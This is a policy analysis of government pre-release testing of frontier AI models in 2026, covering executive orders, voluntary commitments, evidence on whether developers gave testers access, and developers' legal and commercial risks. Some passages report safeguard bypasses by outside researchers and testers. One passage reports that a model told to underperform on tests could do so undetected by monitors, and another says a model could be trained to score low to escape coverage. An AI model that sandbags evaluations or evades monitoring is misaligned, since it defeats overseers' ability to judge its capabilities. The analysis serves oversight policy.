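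The draft and final orders were very similar. The lobbying firm BGR compared them in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) and found two notable differences, both in the section on frontier models. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access instead of 30, and it had officials consult the director of NIST directly instead of through the commerce secretary. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, also called the draft "nearly identical" to the final order. The draft was stricter mainly because it allowed a longer period of access, which was voluntary under both versions.

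Some people in the industry had pushed for 14 days. UK AISI's early estimates give a rough idea of what each period would allow. Fourteen days is enough for automated tests, including checking and reporting, but leaves almost no time for specialists to follow up a worrying result. Thirty days covers the automated tests and one or two weeks of manual work. Ninety days would leave time for several more weeks of investigation after a large jump in capability, and for the developer to fix a problem and the testers to check the fix. Thorough tests probably take longer now, so 30 days may be tighter than those estimates suggest.

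The cut suggests that developers, or their allies in the White House, cared about delay. It does not show that a 90-day limit would have driven developers away, since they could have offered fewer days. They might still have worried that officials would come to expect the full 90 days. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought the industry had won little. He noted that the government still set the standard for covered models and that companies still feared a voluntary system would later become mandatory.

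### A finished framework that outsiders cannot read

On 3 August 2026 a White House official said the framework was complete. The official would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went through it with companies the next day. Axios then reported that the White House did not plan to publish it and would give details only to companies taking part in the process.

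It is not entirely clear how final the agencies' design was. Forlini described the meeting as a review of the current draft, and Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported that talks on the next steps were under way. Most likely, the agencies had finished their design by the deadline but had not yet agreed with each company how to use it.

Some of the framework's contents have leaked. Fortune (2026) reported that it covers models that are closed-source (the developer keeps the weights private), state of the art, and a risk to national security. A person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined either of the last two conditions. If the report is right, the framework excludes open-weight models, even though their release can't be reversed. Axios reported that officials discussed open models at the August meetings,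 but its sources did not elaborate.

Officials also reportedly asked for models as close to launch as possible. This makes the results more relevant, because testers examine nearly the same model that customers will use. It also leaves the developer less time to fix a serious problem without delaying the launch. A developer could provide an early version as well, but the leaked terms do not seem to include such a request.

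Fortune's sources expected officials from several parts of the administration, rather than a single agency, to run the reviews. More people could then have access to a developer's model, and the developer could have no single office to hold responsible for a leak.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy "baffling" and wrote that "We can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Fortune reported that smaller AI companies were also unhappy about it. Keeping the tests themselves secret makes sense, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them and avoid being covered. That reason does not apply to the length of access or the names of the companies taking part.

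The White House had still not released the framework on 10 September, when CBS News looked into it. It does not seem to have been released since, and there is no public list of companies that have joined. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia all took part in the discussions, and the AI Now Institute named the same six as companies in the process. But attending the August briefing does not show that a company joined, since it might have gone only to learn what it was being asked to do. The White House announced no agreements after the meeting, as Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) pointed out.

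### The September commitment

On 29 September 2026, after a meeting with Trump, six companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Later lists name SpaceX, xAI's parent company, instead of xAI. The commitment is voluntary, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises it as internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

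The companies at first set no dates. They agreed some in early December, after meeting the administration's AI task force, which The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* also reported. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| What each company has agreed to do | By |
| --- | --- |
| Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
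| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum company standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members meet to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

None of these steps gives government testers access to a model. The auditor works for the developer, and the published commitments do not require either to share the findings with the government. The audit may not test the model's abilities. An auditor could confirm that a company had followed its own safety procedures without learning whether its model could break into a power company's network.

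The deadlines are also easier to meet than they may appear. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could hire one on 31 December and receive no report for a year. The board meeting is only an aim. By February it should be possible to check whether each company has an auditor and a published plan, but this will provide little evidence of how well the audits work.

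The commitment could still affect government access. If the auditors do thorough work, companies may argue that government testing duplicates it. Or they may find it easier to admit government testers once they have a team and procedures for dealing with outsiders. The White House was also considering whether to give the commitment legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. A law based on the commitment's present terms would require audits and controls, but not government access.

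### Counting the signers

More companies signed the September commitment than CAISI has named, and the two groups are different. In the table, "none known" means there is no public evidence of an agreement, not that the company has refused one.

| Company | CAISI access agreement | In the August 2026 framework talks | September 2026 commitment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Since August 2024, renegotiated | Yes | Signed |
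| OpenAI | Since August 2024, renegotiated | Yes | Signed |
| Google | Since May 2026 (Google DeepMind) | Yes | Signed |
| Microsoft | Since May 2026 | Yes | Not a signatory |
| xAI | Since May 2026 | Not known | Signed |
| Meta | None known; under pressure to sign in June 2026 | Yes | Signed |
| Nvidia | None known | Yes | Signed |
| Amazon | None known | Not known | Not a signatory |

Only four companies have signed both a testing agreement with CAISI and the September commitment. Microsoft agreed to government testing but did not sign the commitment. Meta and Nvidia signed the commitment but have no known agreement with CAISI. Meta also joined the 2023 pledges, so it has twice signed a White House safety document that gave the government no access to its models. As of June, it had still not signed the agreement that did give access. This may reflect slow negotiations more than reluctance,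 but it is a reason not to treat a general safety pledge as a sign that a company will accept testing.

The participation rate depends on which companies count as frontier developers. If the group is the five signatories and Meta, 83% have signed with CAISI. Adding Amazon and Nvidia lowers the rate to 63%, and adding the leading Chinese developers would lower it further unless some have unannounced agreements. Even 63% is far above the less than 2% of eligible defence contractors that joined the Defense Department's programme, though officials had only a handful of AI developers to persuade and could email the last one directly.

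## Whether developers gave the access they agreed to

Companies that sign with CAISI seem to give it models. By late June 2026 all five signatories had reportedly submitted their latest models, whereas fewer than 4% of AIS members sent anything in 2018. There is much less evidence on how often the models arrived before release, or on whether testers had enough time to test them. The best-documented failure was in September 2026, when UK AISI did not get early access to new models from Anthropic, and reportedly from OpenAI, because the White House wanted US agencies to test them first.

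### What the public record contains

The evidence comes from officials, the press and system cards, which are the safety reports that developers publish with their models. The table lists releases for which these sources establish at least one fact about government testing. "Not reported" means that the developer's own account omits the point. A blank cell means that information is missing, not that the answer is no.

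| Release | US testers | UK AISI | Length, depth and effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI o1 (2024) | Yes | Yes | The two governments' testers published a joint report |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Not reported | Not reported | Google later mentioned outside testers |
| Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | | Yes | Less than a week for UK AISI |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Yes, perhaps only after release | | CAISI tested the safeguards before and after Anthropic strengthened them |
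| Anthropic Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | | No | US officials wanted to test first |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | | Reportedly no | US officials wanted to test first |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (September 2026) | | Reportedly no | US officials wanted to test first |

The o1 entry is based on *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, a study of safety documents that uses the joint US and British report as one of its comparisons. The Sonnet entry comes from Charnock and colleagues. Microsoft and xAI have no row because the models they submitted to CAISI were not named in the June report of those submissions. The table also omits newer flagships such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, which is not evidence either way about whether a government tested them.

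The table can't be used to estimate how often developers gave the access they agreed to. Refusals are probably over-represented, because reporters write about disputes far more than about tests that go smoothly. Every "no" in the table also comes from the same month and has the same cause.

### Counting what nobody reported

A developer's failure to mention government testing is weak evidence that no government tested its model. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with a short summary. That summary, *Safety overview* (2026), mentions outside testing but names no testers. The much longer *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) names several private testers, including Gray Swan, Irregular and SecureBio. Anyone who relied on the summary would have missed these testers, and could have missed a government tester in the same way.

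Suppose a developer releases ten models. Public documents show that government testers had access to three before release but not to a fourth, and nobody has reported anything about the other six. The delivery rate is 75% (three of four) if we ignore those six, 30% if we treat them as refusals, and 90% if testers had access to all six.

If *y* releases were tested, *n* were not tested and *u* were unreported, the true rate lies between *y*/(*y* + *n* + *u*) and (*y* + *u*)/(*y* + *n* + *u*). The width of that range is the share of releases that were unreported. For Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, the rate could be 0% or 100%.

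There is some reason to favor the lower figure. A developer whose model did well in a government test would usually want customers to know, so silence is slight evidence that no test took place. But this reasoning has become weaker since June 2026, when officials told CAISI to pause its public reports. Some tests are also classified, and developers may not be free to mention them.

It is also hard to decide which releases to count. Google at first published no safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro because it considered the release "experimental". OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". A developer could use the same arguments to withhold access. Anthropic has already limited its latest promise of early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier in areas relevant to national security". Claude Opus 5 might not qualify, since Anthropic's *System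 Card* (2026) describes it as no more capable overall than Fable 5, which was already on sale.

Such limits are reasonable, because testing every minor update would waste the testers' time. But they can change the delivery rate a great deal. If four of the six unreported models in the example were minor updates, the range would narrow from 30–90% to 50–83%. Anyone judging a scheme should decide which releases count before learning which ones the testers received, because otherwise they might be tempted to excuse each missing model.

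### More than 40 evaluations

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, including some of advanced models that, in NIST's words, "remain unreleased". At least some developers had therefore handed over models before release. They may have done so well in advance, since CAISI had finished its tests and the models still weren't public. (It is also possible that the developers never meant to release them.)

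The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* likewise reports that only some of the evaluations were of unreleased models. The rest presumably took place after release, when CAISI can test open-weight models without the developer's help.

The total also counts evaluations rather than models, so ten models tested four times each would produce the same figure as 40 models tested once. Suppose 25 of the 40 evaluations took place after release and the other 15 covered eight models before release. Developers would then have given pre-release access to 80% of their major models if they released ten in that period, but only 40% if they released 20. NIST has not published the figures needed to calculate the actual share.

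It is also unclear which developers supplied the models. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed their agreements only when NIST announced the total, so most of the earlier submissions probably came from OpenAI and Anthropic. The total is therefore better evidence of CAISI's activity than of broad participation. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) argues that CAISI's credibility will depend on whether its tests change what companies release, not on how many models it has evaluated.

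### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, Google committed to publishing its models' capabilities and limitations and to being open about its risk assessments. In spring 2025 it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available without a model card, its name for a system card. When Fortune (2025) asked about this, a Google DeepMind spokesperson replied on 2 April that the model had undergone "pre-release testing" and that a report was "forthcoming". The spokesperson listed two kinds of tests, internal evaluations and "assurance evaluations".

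The campaign group PauseAI compiled a timeline of what followed. On 9 April Google did not answer Fortune's direct questions about whether UK AISI had been involved. A week later it published the model card, which did not mention any outside testing. On 28 April it added a reference to "third party external testers". PauseAI prepared the timeline for an open letter and had a strong incentive to select events that looked bad for Google, but anyone can check the dates against the documents.

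In its April revision of the model card, Google reported that outsiders had tested the model, which the first version had not mentioned. A forecaster who recorded "no outside testing" on 16 April would have had to correct it 12 days later. It is unclear from either version whether UK AISI was among the testers.

Google clearly published late, and it may or may not have given UK AISI the model. It would be wrong to record this as a broken promise of access, because the Seoul commitments Fortune described were about publishing information, and Google did not sign with CAISI until a year later.

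Meta also published little. Fortune reported that its model card for Llama 4, released at about the same time, was similar in length and detail to Google's, and that safety experts criticised it too. Google promised a fuller report "once per model family". One critic worried that this would leave out specialised versions of a model, which can behave very differently from the original.

A comment about Gemini 3 on the AI blog thezvi proposed that developers name their outside testers, and that the testers confirm the basic facts on the day of release, even if their full reports take longer. A government tester could simply state the date it received the model. That would settle most of the unreported cases without revealing anything about the model's weaknesses.

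### Britain's lost access in September 2026

UK AISI had been testing leading developers' models before release for some time, but in September 2026 it did not get access to test Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's announcement said the model was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations". On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites reports that UK AISI would not get access to test these either.

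The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to hold new models back from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico reported the request, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). An American official explained that "they're American companies" and that the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners.

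Anthropic appeared to have complied with the request. It declined to comment to Politico, but said in its announcement of Mythos 5.1 that it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible. OpenAI also declined to comment. The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5.1, because Stan reports that UK AISI's director acknowledged the lack of access. For the three models launched on 22 September, the evidence consists of press reports about a request.

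UK AISI could still have learned something about Mythos 5.1 from Fable 5.1, a version of the same model that Anthropic released publicly with stronger safeguards in fields such as biology and cyber security. But those are the fields where a safety tester most needs to see what the model can do with its safeguards relaxed.

These missed tests count as failures to give Britain the agreed access, but they are poor evidence that developers were unwilling to give it. An American official had made a request to the companies, and refusing it would have been a considerable risk because the US government had used export controls in June to stop Anthropic giving its newest models to foreigners.

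On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the policy. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), Reuters' account in The Straits Times, says American developers could again give Britain early access without falling out with the White House. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters. The reversal only permits sharing, so it shouldn't count as evidence that developers gave access until UK AISI or a developer names a model shared under it.

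The official had told Politico that testing in America first "has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Such a policy can shorten Britain's test even when it doesn't prevent it. If a developer has a model ready 20 days before launch and US agencies test it for the first 14 days, UK AISI has six days left. UK AISI had about that long to test Sonnet 4.5, although there is no evidence that American testing was the reason.

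### Whether tests changed anything

Government testing has led developers to strengthen their safeguards. In earlier work with Anthropic, CAISI found ways to get past a model's safety mechanisms, and SecureWorld reports that the company then patched the weaknesses. OpenAI also patched weaknesses that CAISI and UK AISI found in 2025 tests. Neither case shows that a developer would delay a launch if the testers asked it to.

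Anthropic's release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 is harder to interpret. Anthropic built both from the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners. On 12 June, the US government imposed its export controls. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly, so it suspended both models for everyone.

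The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software weaknesses. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the danger was small. Anthropic tested less capable models, including some from rivals, and found that many could identify the same weaknesses. It nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after Anthropic suspended it.

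CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change, and according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic had a commercial interest in repeating that verdict, and CAISI has not published a report to compare it with. Anthropic also doesn't say when CAISI tested the original safeguards. CAISI may have tested them before the launch and missed the weakness, or found it and considered it minor, or not tested them until after Amazon's report. The first would count against the quality of the test, while the last would be a failure to deliver the agreed access.

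The change to Fable 5 shows that the government could get a developer to alter a model quickly, but not that voluntary testing before release led to the change. Researchers at another company found the weakness, and the government used export controls to put pressure on the developer.

Officials have also influenced a release by request. In July, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC story, reported that the administration had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6's release. CNBC's sources said that officials were also deciding which organisations could use the most advanced models, a choice developers had previously made. A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases. It is unclear whether a test result prompted the request to OpenAI, so the request can't be counted as an effect of testing either.

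After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic promised that for major advances it would give US agencies access to the safeguards as well as the model, assign technical staff to help the evaluators and contribute computing power. It also promised to share new safeguards when it fixes a significant weakness, so that the agencies can test them independently. These promises cover the depth of access better than most public commitments do, although Anthropic set no minimum number of days.

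### How much a tester can learn

The GPT-6 Astra system card shows why depth of access matters. OpenAI measured how often Astra would complete defensive security tasks with its ordinary safeguards and in a version for vetted defenders. One type of task was to write code demonstrating that a known kind of flaw could be exploited. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks with ordinary safeguards and 92% in the version for defenders.

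A tester with only the ordinary version could have concluded that Astra was almost useless for this work. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* notes that developers deliberately keep the models businesses can buy somewhat less capable than they know their models can be.

Testers also need enough time. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra worked on its own to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used web browser. It first succeeded after 29 hours, but experts found that the browser version lacked some of its usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to succeed against the official version, for a total of 41. A tester with five days could complete only two attempts of that length in a row. Running attempts in parallel would help, but experts would still have to check the results, and in this test their check changed the conclusion.

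Testers may also need longer access because a model can hide its abilities. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on tests, the model could do so without the company's monitors noticing. OpenAI did not find Astra doing this on its own in normal use, and in the company's alignment tests Astra stayed within safety limits better than its predecessor. But a low score in a short test is now weaker evidence that a model is safe, so testers need time to look for other explanations for it.

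The access OpenAI gave its private testers gives some idea of what good access looks like. Four specialist companies received grey-box access to Astra through a special interface that showed which layer of the safeguards had blocked each request. This let them look for weak points more systematically than a customer could. OpenAI's own staff had even more access, including to the model's written reasoning and the company's internal safeguard policies. A government tester with less access than the private companies would struggle to add much to their work.

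The testers' own resources also limit how much they can test. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget. One part of OpenAI's automated search for weaknesses in its Astra model used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia AI chip. At an assumed price of $1.50 an hour, that would cost $300,000, or 3% of CAISI's annual budget. Even if CAISI got every model it asked for, it might not be able to test them all thoroughly. Anthropic's offer of computing power would help, but it would also make the testers more dependent on a company whose models they test.

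Testing a version close to release only partly solves the problem, because developers keep changing their products and releasing new ones. The filter that Anthropic added to Fable 5 made any earlier test of the safeguards out of date within weeks. OpenAI launched always-on agents built on Astra on 29 September, less than four weeks after the model itself. The same model may pose different risks when it runs continuously and can act for its user.

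### What testers may publish

Outsiders now depend almost entirely on developers to learn what US testers found. CAISI had not resumed publishing its research by November 2026, although members of Congress had started asking in August why it had stopped. By then it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and it had no permanent director. The White House had forced out one director in April after four days in the job, and his replacement resigned a few months later.

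In an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, two former officials said that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring CAISI more influence and money. Both could be right, since a more influential CAISI might get deeper access from developers while the public learned even less about the results.

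The framework created under the June 2026 order is no easier to examine. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under freedom of information law and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

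CAISI has good reasons to keep some results secret, since a detailed account of a weakness could help an attacker. But those reasons don't prevent it from publishing the name of each model it tested, the dates of its access and whether the safeguards were on. Without those facts, a developer that gives testers a month with a helpful-only version gets no more public credit than one that offers three days with an ordinary interface.

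## What a developer risks by giving access

Delay is probably the biggest drawback of giving access, and a developer can avoid most of it by letting government testers work at the same time as its own. The legal risks are harder to estimate. US law protects a company's trade secrets fairly well once the government has them, but it does little to stop regulators, or people who sue the company, from using what the tests found. The 2015 Act protects information about some of the software flaws that a model finds, but almost certainly not the model itself.

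Frontier developers are already exposed to legal action. In 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and subscribers sued four developers under antitrust law. Neither action arose from a developer giving the government access to a model.

A developer's lawyer and head of product would probably worry about seven things:

| Risk | What US law offers | Where it falls short |
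| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights or methods leak | Federal employees who disclose trade secrets commit a crime | Punishment can't undo a leak |
| Plaintiffs use test results | Very little | Courts can order the developer to hand over its copy |
| Regulators use test results | Limits on the use of cyber threat indicators | No equivalent for models |
| Someone files a public records request | An exemption for trade secrets and confidential business information | It may not cover the government's own findings |
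| Antitrust claims | Companies may lobby the government together | They may not agree on release dates |
| Findings become classified | A company's own earlier work normally stays unclassified | Engineers without clearances can't see the findings |
| Delay | No law makes the developer wait | A rival may launch first |

### Leaked weights and methods

A leak of the model's weights would do the most damage, but most tests don't require the developer to share them. A leak would more often expose something less damaging, such as a launch date, a training method or a way around the safeguards.

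The main protection is the Trade Secrets Act. A federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority can face a fine, up to a year in prison and dismissal. The Supreme Court decided in Chrysler v. Brown (1979) that a company can't sue under the Act. The company can, however, ask a court to stop an agency from releasing its information. The Act applies mainly to federal employees, so a contractor who helps with a test may not be bound to secrecy without signing a separate confidentiality agreement.

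A company may also be able to claim compensation. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government can owe a company money for disclosing trade secrets it had explicitly promised to keep confidential. Compensation would do little to repair the harm if a rival obtained the weights, but the ruling gives developers a reason to get a promise of confidentiality in writing.

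The June 2026 order adds little protection for developers, because they can't enforce the protections it calls for. After it came out, lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine listed the legal and confidentiality protections among the open questions. The framework is secret, so probably only the companies in the talks know the answers.

### Public records requests

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request a federal agency's records. One exemption covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from a company. In Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the agency has promised to keep it private. Weights and unreleased designs should easily meet that test. An agency considering releasing such material must usually warn the company first,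 so that the company can object.

Test results are less protected from disclosure, because the exemption covers what an agency obtains from a company and a CAISI report is partly the government's own work. CAISI could still withhold passages that reveal the developer's secrets, and other exemptions might cover drafts or classified material. But a bare score, such as the share of hacking tasks that a model completed, would be harder to withhold. This is a prediction from the wording of the law, and no court seems to have ruled on an AI test report.

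A research agreement would close most of this gap. Federal laboratories can sign cooperative research and development agreements with companies, and the law forbids a laboratory to disclose confidential business information it gets from its partner. The laboratory may also keep the results of the joint work confidential for up to five years, if they would have been confidential had they come from the company.

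It isn't clear that any developer has this protection. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* described the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI as memoranda of understanding. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quoted a spokesperson as saying in May 2026 that the current versions "reflect updated MOUs". A memorandum doesn't automatically bring the statutory protection, although a developer could also have signed a research or nondisclosure agreement.

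The June order can't fill the gap either, because only Congress can create a new exemption. But the president controls the rules for classifying information, and properly classified records are exempt. Results from the order's classified tests may therefore be safe from requests.

### Is a model a cyber threat indicator?

Cyber threat indicators have much stronger protection from public records requests, because the 2015 Act gives agencies no discretion to release them. A developer might therefore hope its model counts as an indicator.

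The U.S. Code's *§ 650. Definitions* (2024) defines an indicator as information "necessary to describe or identify" one of several things, including a security vulnerability and a method of defeating a security control. A vulnerability can be any attribute of hardware, software or a procedure that could help someone defeat a security control. Security controls are measures that protect an information system or the information in it from unauthorised interference.

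| What the developer hands over | Is it an indicator? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A flaw that the model found in a web browser | Yes | It is a security vulnerability |
| A prompt that makes an AI assistant leak its user's emails | Probably | It defeats a control that keeps information private |
| A prompt that gets past a filter on biological weapons | Probably not | The filter doesn't protect an information system |
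| A score on a set of hacking tests | Probably not | It measures an ability without identifying a flaw |
| The model or its weights | Almost certainly not | They contain far more than any description of a flaw needs |

DHS and DOJ's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024) lists a vulnerability that a software publisher discovers in its own product as an example of a cyber threat indicator. This should apply whether a person or a model discovers the vulnerability.

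In the same guidance, the departments say that the entire contents of a hacked computer's hard drive would probably fall outside the Act, although indicators extracted from the drive would qualify. By the same reasoning, a model's weights would probably fall outside it too, since most of what they contain has nothing to do with any particular weakness. The guidance doesn't have the force of law, so a court could disagree.

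A prompt that gets hacking help from a model is harder to classify, because the safeguard it defeats protects other people's computers, not the one the model runs on. The definition refers to "an information system" without specifying whose, so a lawyer could argue that the prompt counts. But an action that only breaks a consumer product's terms of service is not a cybersecurity threat under the law, and getting around a chatbot's safeguards may be no more than that.

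The Act also covers "defensive measures", which include techniques that detect vulnerabilities in a system. A model that a bank uses to scan its own software might qualify, but a developer that submits a model for testing isn't using it to defend anything. The definition also excludes measures that give unauthorised access to other people's systems, and gaining such access is one of the abilities that testers want to test for.

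A developer that reports a flaw to CAISI or the NSA gets only part of the protection, even if the flaw clearly qualifies. Immunity from lawsuits generally depends on using the Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) channel, and DHS and DOJ warn that a report sent to another agency doesn't gain immunity even if that agency immediately forwards it there. But a developer that first reports the flaw through the DHS channel can then discuss the threat with another agency and keep its immunity for any indicators it shares.

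The Act protects information that a company provides to the government, so it probably doesn't cover flaws that CAISI's testers discover themselves.

The Congressional Research Service reports that some observers want Congress to broaden the Act's definitions when it renews the law. The partial protection for flaws lasts only as long as Congress keeps renewing the Act.

### Test results in court

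Suppose CAISI tells a developer in March that its model can guide a beginner through an attack on a hospital. The developer adds a filter and releases the model in April. In June an attacker gets past the filter and uses the model to shut down a hospital, which sues the developer. The hospital's lawyers request a copy of CAISI's March feedback to argue that the developer knew of the danger.

People suing a developer could probably obtain the feedback it received from government testers. Courts can order a company to produce relevant documents, and there is no general exception for such feedback. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 preserves legal privilege when a company gives cyber threat indicators to the government, but it doesn't make ordinary test results privileged.

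People can disagree about how much the feedback would hurt the developer. It proves that the developer knew of the danger, but also that it looked for problems and responded. The hospital might be able to prove that the developer knew without the feedback, because developers run their own tests and often publish the results, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra. A government test adds most to the legal risk when it finds a new problem and the developer releases the model without fixing it.

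The 2002 law on critical infrastructure information might keep some submissions out of court, such as a developer's warning that its model can break into power-grid software. But it protects only what a company gives to the Department of Homeland Security, so a report to CAISI wouldn't be protected. The law also wouldn't stop the hospital from seeking the same facts from the developer's own files.

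### Use by regulators

The 2015 Act's limits on regulators apply only to indicators and defensive measures. Nothing comparable limits how regulators use the results of a model test.

CAISI isn't a regulator, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers most export controls on commercial technology. In June, information from Amazon's researchers led to export controls on Fable 5. That information didn't come from a voluntary government test, but a worrying result from CAISI could presumably lead to the same response, and the public terms of its agreements don't rule this out.

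The FTC's investigation shows how much information a regulator can demand from developers without help from testers. A spokesperson confirmed in October that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. The FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Walker (2026) reports in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the investigation came amid scrutiny of security incidents that had not previously been public.

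A developer therefore can't keep its safety records from the FTC by refusing CAISI access, but giving access will create another set of documents that the FTC can request.

### Antitrust claims

In the antitrust suit, filed on 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of agreeing to slow AI development. They want to represent other subscribers across the country. Huamani (2026) describes the case in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

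The plaintiffs rely mainly on public statements. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate in slowing down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed the same day. The plaintiffs argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. These allegations show how easily a developer can attract a lawsuit, but they don't show that it would lose.

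The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation. Their objection therefore doesn't cover a developer that decides on its own to give CAISI a model. The risk would arise if several developers agreed with one another to hold back new models for 30 days.

Encouragement from officials probably wouldn't make such an agreement lawful. The Supreme Court ruled in United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil (1940) that officials' informal approval doesn't give companies immunity. The 2015 Act's antitrust exemption wouldn't help either, because it doesn't cover exchanges of information about "future competitive planning", which would probably include release dates.

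Developers disagree about how much this risk should deter them. Amodei wanted the government to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, but Altman said there was no need to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Developers can avoid most of the risk by each dealing with the government separately and keeping their launch plans from one another.

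### Findings that become classified

President Obama's 2009 classification rules let officials classify information only if the government owns, produces or controls it. A developer's own earlier research therefore normally stays unclassified, but the government could classify its testers' findings. Nuclear weapons design is an exception because the Atomic Energy Act restricts information about it even when a private company produces that information, although the courts have never settled how far this restriction extends.

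Classification can make a test much less useful to the developer. Suppose the NSA discovers that a model can exploit a flaw in military equipment. The NSA might tell the developer's head of security, who has a clearance, but the head of security couldn't explain the problem to an engineer who could fix it by retraining the model but has no clearance. The company might also be unable to describe the result to customers or in its system card.

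Developers can prepare for this by getting clearances for some of their engineers as well as their executives. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues also suggest this in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*.

### The cost of delay

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $185 million a day. Suppose a new model would add 10% to that, or $18.5 million a day. If the company finishes its own tests and then waits 30 days for the government's, it loses about $555 million in revenue. It would avoid that loss if the government's tests ran alongside its own and finished no later.

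The company forgoes revenue of *r* × *g* × *w*, where *r* is its daily revenue, *g* is the proportion that the new model would add, and *w* is the number of extra days it waits. If its own tests take 20 days, the government's take 30 and both start together, the company waits only ten extra days and forgoes $185 million.

If the tests don't overlap, the cost depends heavily on how long access lasts. On the same assumptions, the 14 days that some in the industry wanted would cost about $260 million, and the 90 days in the rejected draft order would cost about $1.7 billion.

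If a new model would raise a developer's revenue by 10%, a 30-day wait costs the equivalent of three days' revenue, whatever the developer's size. But a smaller company that is trying to catch up might expect its new model to raise revenue by 50%, and so lose 15 days' revenue. Delay is therefore likely to deter the developers with the most to gain from a launch.

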